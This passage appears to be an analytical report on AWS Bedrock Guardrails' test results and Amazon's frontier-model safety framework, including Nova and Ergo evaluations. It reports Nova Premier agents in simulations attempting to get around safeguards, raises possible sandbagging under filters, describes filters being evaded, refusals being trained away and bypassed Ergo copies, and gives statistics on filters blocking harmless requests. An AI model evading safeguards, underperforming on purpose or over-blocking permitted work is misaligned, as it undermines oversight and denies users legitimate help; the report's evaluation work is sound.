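| Method | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Accuracy |
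|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| LINC, an earlier system based on logic | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 37.4% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several responses for consistency | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 83.8% |

AWS's system was therefore right in 42.4% of all its decisions, which is its accuracy in the usual sense. It recognised only 15% of the correct answers. If the advertised 99% is this soundness figure, "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a misleading description of it. A check that approved nothing would have 100% soundness, and one that approved everything would still have 67% on this test.

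In the test, 94.4% of "valid" verdicts were right, so about one in 18 was wrong. This is the more useful number for a shop that has just received such a verdict.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards caution. They argue that in a regulated industry, a wrong approval can do harm, while an unapproved answer can be sent back to the model for revision or passed to staff. This is a reasonable design for a bank. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the system judged valid from 9% to 46%, still less than half. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average.

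The policies in the main test were uncorrected machine translations. In a smaller study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human work raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. That test had only 62 cases, of which 18 should have been rejected, and zero errors in 18 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The researchers also warn that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make.

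In June 2026, AWS was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

### Tests of the content filters

AWS's main claim about harmful text and images is that Guardrails block "up to 88%" of them. The product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, omits the test set, the filter settings and the share of harmless content that the filters blocked. The 88% means little without that last figure, because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

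Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 filters, including Bedrock's, on more than 100,000 examples. They took rules from over 150 real policies and laws, had language models write examples that broke each rule, and then wrote safe examples on the same subjects. Most of the researchers are academics, but two are affiliated with Virtue AI, which sells AI security products. The table gives the share of unsafe examples that three of the filters caught:

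| Subject | Bedrock Guardrails | Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 27% | 79% | 1% |
| Law | 33% | 74% | 0.3% |
| Education | 44% | 84% | 2% |
| Finance | 53% | 86% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity | 80% | 90% | 2% |

Bedrock therefore missed between 20% and 73% of the unsafe examples, depending on the subject. IBM's filter also scored higher in every subject on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. The widest gap in the table was on the EU AI Act, where Bedrock scored 28 out of 100 and IBM's filter scored 68.

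The test put Bedrock at a disadvantage because many of the broken rules concern problems, such as bias in insurance or forged legal documents, that don't fit well into its six content categories. A law firm could add denied topics to cover some of them. The results also date from 2025, and AWS has probably changed the filters since. Even so, the results are far from 88%, and they show that a customer in a specialised field should not rely on the standard categories.

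Other filters do much better on easier material. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) evaluated 33 systems, though not every system on every task. One task was to tell 1,100 plainly harmful requests from 300 plainly harmless ones. The three best systems caught 93% to 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged under 2% of the harmless ones. Every dedicated jailbreak detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of harmless requests phrased like attacks. One caught 95% of real attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless imitations.

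*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is not an independent comparison. The researchers work for Beijing Caizhi Tech and tested Bedrock, Microsoft's filter and Lakera Guard against DKnownAI Guard, the product they set out to evaluate.

People can also evade filters on purpose. Kang and colleagues got some unsafe examples past each of the five strongest filters they attacked. Bedrock's filters were not among those five.

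### Why most blocked requests may be harmless

Even a good filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmless requests are usually far more common. Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which one in a thousand is harmful. A filter that catches 88% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 880 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

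| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

About 92% of the blocked requests are harmless. To block equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, the filter would have to block fewer than one in 1,100 harmless requests. If 5% of requests were harmful instead, the same filter would block 44,000 harmful requests and 9,500 harmless ones. A customer therefore needs to know how common harmful requests are in its application before choosing a strength setting.

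The leading filter in *BELLS-O* flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but a test this small cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. A filter with that rate would still flag none of them about one time in twenty.

### Where the filters apply

Guardrails work only where a customer switches them on, so each team in a large organisation used to have to configure its own. In April 2026, AWS announced the general availability of a feature that lets a central security team impose a guardrail on every use of Bedrock models across the organisation's accounts (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). The feature does not support Automated Reasoning checks, according to AWS, and administrators who enter a guardrail's address incorrectly can block their colleagues from using the models at all.

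Agents need checks at more points than chatbots do. An agent that handles returns might read an email, look up an order and issue a refund, and each step carries a different risk. In June 2026, AWS introduced InvokeGuardrailChecks, an API that lets developers run chosen filters at any step. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) explains that the API only returns scores, and the developer's software determines whether to block, retry or carry on. The API covers harmful content, prompt attacks and personal information, but not grounding or Automated Reasoning checks.

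A filter that checks one message at a time can miss an attack that builds up over a conversation. It can also flag an ordinary instruction, such as telling a coding agent to ignore certain files, as an attack. On 29 November 2026, AWS announced checks that take earlier messages into account and can flag a risky action before the agent takes it. They are available only to approved customers in two US regions, and AWS published no performance figures, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). Two days later, AWS previewed Greenlight, a separate service that keeps agents within rules set by the company using them, according to Faisal's *AWS re:Invent* (2026).

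None of these tools changes the model itself. If a guardrail blocks an insulting answer, the model is just as likely to write another one, and an application that uses the same model without a guardrail will show such answers to its users. Making the model less likely to write insults takes further training, which is Amazon's responsibility for Nova.

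## How does Amazon decide whether its own frontier models are safe to release?

Bedrock Guardrails deal mostly with everyday problems, such as insults or leaked card numbers. Amazon has separate rules for its own frontier models, the most capable ones it develops. These rules cover severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon.

Amazon's rules stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other developers endorsed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, at the time of the next summit in Paris, after feedback from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Amazon promised to review the framework at least once a year. In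 January 2026 its testers were still using the original version.

### The three thresholds

Amazon sets three Critical Capability Thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs appropriate safeguards before public release. Two depend on "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with other available tools, such as internet search.

| Area | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
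|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Give "expert-level, interactive instruction" with material uplift beyond public research or tools, enough for a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" |
| Offensive cyber operations | Give material uplift, beyond public research or tools, that lets a "moderately skilled actor" find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their development and exploitation |
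| Automated AI research and development | Replace human researchers and automate all the work of creating and releasing frontier models, where the resulting models will pose severe risk |

Amazon counts someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, for example, as a moderately skilled actor. It sets no numerical threshold for "material" uplift, so its testers have to judge whether a given improvement counts.

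The third threshold is so high that a model could do 90% of the work of building its successor without reaching it. Amazon expects benefits from automated research, but worries that it could also speed up the development of models that pose the other two dangers.

### From test to decision

Amazon evaluates models during training and again before release. Amazon describes the following process:

1. In a "maximal capability evaluation", testers look for the outer limits of what the model can do in the three areas.
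2. If the model reaches a threshold, the testers report this to the senior vice-president for the team that developed it, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel.
3. Senior leaders review and approve a plan for safeguards.
4. In a "safeguards evaluation", testers check whether the safeguards work, for instance by preventing malicious users from reliably obtaining the dangerous help.
5. Senior leaders review the results and decide whether to release the model. If the safeguards are inadequate, Amazon holds the model back until it has added better ones.

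The first evaluation has to measure what the model can do without its safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a bank's computers may be unable to explain it, or it may be able to but have been trained to refuse. In the second case, anyone who bypasses the refusal will get the answer.

Amazon tests its frontier models with automated benchmarks, uplift studies and "red teaming", in which experts try to draw out harmful behaviour. In an uplift study, researchers give the model to one group and only ordinary tools to another, then compare their results. Suppose 10% of 400 people complete a harmless stand-in task without the model, and 15% of another 400 complete it with the model. The estimated uplift is five percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the study would just detect it. If the researchers split the same 800 people equally among four kinds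 of weapon, the margin for each would be about nine points, and they could easily miss a five-point uplift.

### Two Nova models

The Nova Responsible AI team has published evaluations of two models, Nova Premier in July 2025 and Nova 2.0 Lite in January 2026. In both, Krishna and colleagues concluded that the model was below all three thresholds and safe to release.

Customers already had both models by then. Amazon released Nova Premier in April 2025, and AWS's service card for Nova 2 Lite covers the version current on 2 December that year. Amazon had promised to publish information about its safety evaluations in connection with each launch, but these detailed reports came at least about two months later.

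The table compares the two models with Nova Pro, from the first Nova generation:

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Choosing the fix for a faulty laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, open answers | 11% | 23% | 24% |
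| Solving problems in virology laboratories | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges, alone | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Hacking challenges, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Nova 2.0 Lite scored the same as Nova Pro on factual biology questions and eight percentage points higher on factual chemistry questions. Its scores on practical laboratory problems were 13 to 15 points higher. On the virology test, both newer models outscored expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% even with internet access.

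### Weapons

Answering test questions is much easier than making a weapon, so Amazon also worked with an outside assessor, Nemesys Insights. For Nova Premier, Nemesys chose 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each response. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the other 78 directly. Those 78 included 44 that experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond", which Krishna and colleagues report as a 61% failure rate. The experts gave the direct answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

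Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that is "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. This seems fair, because the model's answers were accurate but incomplete. The model also failed to refuse most of the prompts that mattered most. But the test covered only biology, and it was not an uplift study as defined above, because Krishna and colleagues describe no comparison group. They call the test exploratory and promise more rigorous ones.

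The study of Nova 2.0 Lite was much larger, with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys put the model below the overall CBRN threshold but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological area, where the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and its monitoring of the topic.

Krishna and colleagues do not give the size of this uplift, the number of participants in each area, or any test results for the new filters. "Overall" is also puzzling, because Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon". A model that crossed it for one kind of weapon would need safeguards even if it gave little or no help with the other three. The conclusion may well be right, since better attack plans are still far from a weapon that a non-expert can reliably build, but readers can't check how close the model came to the threshold.

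### Cyberattacks

In the hacking challenges, a model has to recover a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw in a program. On a set of 40 challenges, Nova 2.0 Lite's unaided score is equivalent to four successes, compared with one for each of the older models. The gain is 7.5 percentage points, which Krishna and colleagues describe as 7.5%, and most of it came from easy challenges.

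Testers also tried Nova 2.0 Lite on simulated company networks. The model worked first alone, then with extra information, and finally as an assistant to a human tester. The testers saw a marginal improvement in cloud security tasks and judged that the model would not materially increase a moderately skilled attacker's capabilities.

Amazon's tests of Nova Premier did not clearly separate the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards. In one challenge, content filters blocked the model before it produced a working attack. In several others, it described the right method but did not finish, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that this reflected its safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the scores understate what Nova Premier could do for someone who got around that training. The model may instead have been unable to finish, which would be more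 reassuring.

Amazon's own cybersecurity teams made the final judgement on Nova Premier's cybersecurity risks. The two named outside reviewers, Nemesys and METR, covered weapons and AI research.

### AI research

Amazon tested the models' research ability with engineering tasks from RE-Bench, a public benchmark. In one task, the agent must repair a language model that has a damaged component. Nova 2.0 Lite identified that a working reference model used a different name for the same component. It then tried to copy that component into the damaged model without checking its size, and the repair failed. In another task, the agent kept redesigning a model and never trained it.

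METR rescored Nova Premier's work on six tasks and found that every solution was broken or materially worse than the reference solution. For Nova 2.0 Lite, METR relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. It concluded that neither model had crossed the threshold for automated research. The conclusion is convincing even though METR relied on Amazon's data, because models that fail such tasks are very far from replacing a research team.

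METR also noticed that filters were running during some of Nova Premier's tests. It recommended repeating those tests with the safeguards off to rule out "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability. Krishna and colleagues do not report that this was done in the later evaluation, although Amazon gave METR information to help rule out a severe underestimate of the model's ability.

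Krishna and colleagues write in both reports that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release. METR's own statement on Nova 2.0 Lite covers only the threshold for automated research.

### What the thresholds do not cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Amazon among twelve developers with published policies. Capability thresholds are the first element METR identifies in these policies, so Amazon's basic approach is common. The list includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, which suggests that those companies had already revised theirs.

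Amazon promises less about what it will do when a model crosses a threshold than it did in Seoul. If its safeguards are inadequate, it will not release the model to the public, but it does not promise to stop training the model or using it internally. Controlling public release makes sense for preventing misuse by customers, but it comes late for the risks of automated research, since a model that could replace Amazon's researchers would probably do so inside Amazon first. METR evidently considered this, because it obtained information from Amazon that put an upper limit on the time between internal use of Nova 2.0 Lite and its release. Amazon also has security rules that protect unreleased models from theft.

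Amazon also has no threshold for a model that acts against its developers' wishes, though it has tested for such behaviour. In 100 simulated projects, Krishna and colleagues had groups of AI agents work together or compete. Judge models flagged 32.2% of the Nova Premier agents and 17.4% of the Nova Pro agents for problems such as unsafe use of tools or attempts to get around safeguards. Krishna and colleagues attribute the higher rate to Nova Premier's more complex interactions and add that none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. Those thresholds concern weapons, hacking and fully automated research, so an agent could evade its safeguards in every round without crossing one.

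METR looked through the simulations for early signs of sabotage or strategic deception and found none, which is somewhat reassuring. The evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite contains no results from such simulations.

Amazon's senior leaders decide whether to release a model, and they also have a commercial interest in releasing it. They can delay a launch, and Amazon can see through its central governance programme whether teams follow the framework. But no one outside the company can veto a release, and Amazon gives no reason in the framework for keeping the decision entirely internal.

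### Ergo and the limits of safeguards

In the framework, Amazon had listed the AGI Lab, which it closed in its 2026 reorganisation, as one of its investments in safety research. On 1 December a group called Frontier Model Research released Ergo, a model for programming and other long tasks. Ergo is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it. Amazon (2026) said customers wanted the control this gives them, such as running a model on their own hardware or adapting it with their own data.

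Amazon calls Ergo a frontier model, so under its own framework it had to evaluate Ergo before release and publish information about the results in the model's documentation. The benchmarks in the launch announcement measure useful work. In Amazon's tests, Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and 21.3% on a science benchmark, compared with 71.2% and 67.9% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores cannot show whether Ergo is below the thresholds. The Nova evaluations can't either, because Ergo is a new model and its main skill, programming, is useful for both hacking and AI research.

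Most of the safeguards that Amazon lists in the framework become weaker once someone has the weights:

| Safeguard | After a download |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | The gap remains, but the new user can train the model on such material |
| Training the model to refuse | The refusals remain at first, but further training can remove them |
| Training the model to resist harmful retraining | This may slow an attacker, who can keep trying in private |
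| Filters on prompts and answers | They work only if whoever runs the model installs them |
| Responding to incidents | Amazon can fix the copy on Bedrock but cannot recall the others |
| Protecting the weights from theft | This no longer has a purpose |

Amazon says in the framework that it protects weights because someone who obtained them could remove or bypass a model's guardrails. Anyone can do this with Ergo, so the safety of the release depends almost entirely on the first evaluation. Amazon can release Ergo consistently with the framework if the model stays below the thresholds even after hostile retraining, but filters can't make up for a failure to do so. Amazon could strengthen its filters when Nemesys found radiological uplift in Nova 2.0 Lite, but it can't do that for a copy of Ergo on someone else's computer.

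AWS relies heavily on filters for a model it sells for another developer. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, welcomed the return of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to Bedrock with stronger guardrails. She wrote that the guardrails' most important purpose was to keep adversaries from using the model for deep research into software vulnerabilities. AWS's red team helped Anthropic improve them, and requests that trigger them go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Herzog also argued that companies, governments and universities should have the chance to protect their systems before adversaries gain much stronger tools. Releasing a less capable model more freely is reasonable, but Amazon needs evidence that Ergo is less capable in the dangerous areas too.

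Ergo's size is a partial barrier to misuse. Its smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-centre graphics processors, depending on the type, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). That is too much for a home computer, but a well-funded group could run it. People without the hardware can rent access. By 3 December, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers, including Bedrock.

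Amazon's remaining control is the licence, which KIberblick reports forbids users from deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. KIberblick also reports that altered versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating a day after the launch. Anyone who uses them breaks the licence, but to enforce it Amazon would have to find out, which is difficult when the model runs on a private server. Unless Amazon exempts safety testing, the ban would also cover researchers who follow METR's advice and test a model with its safeguards off.
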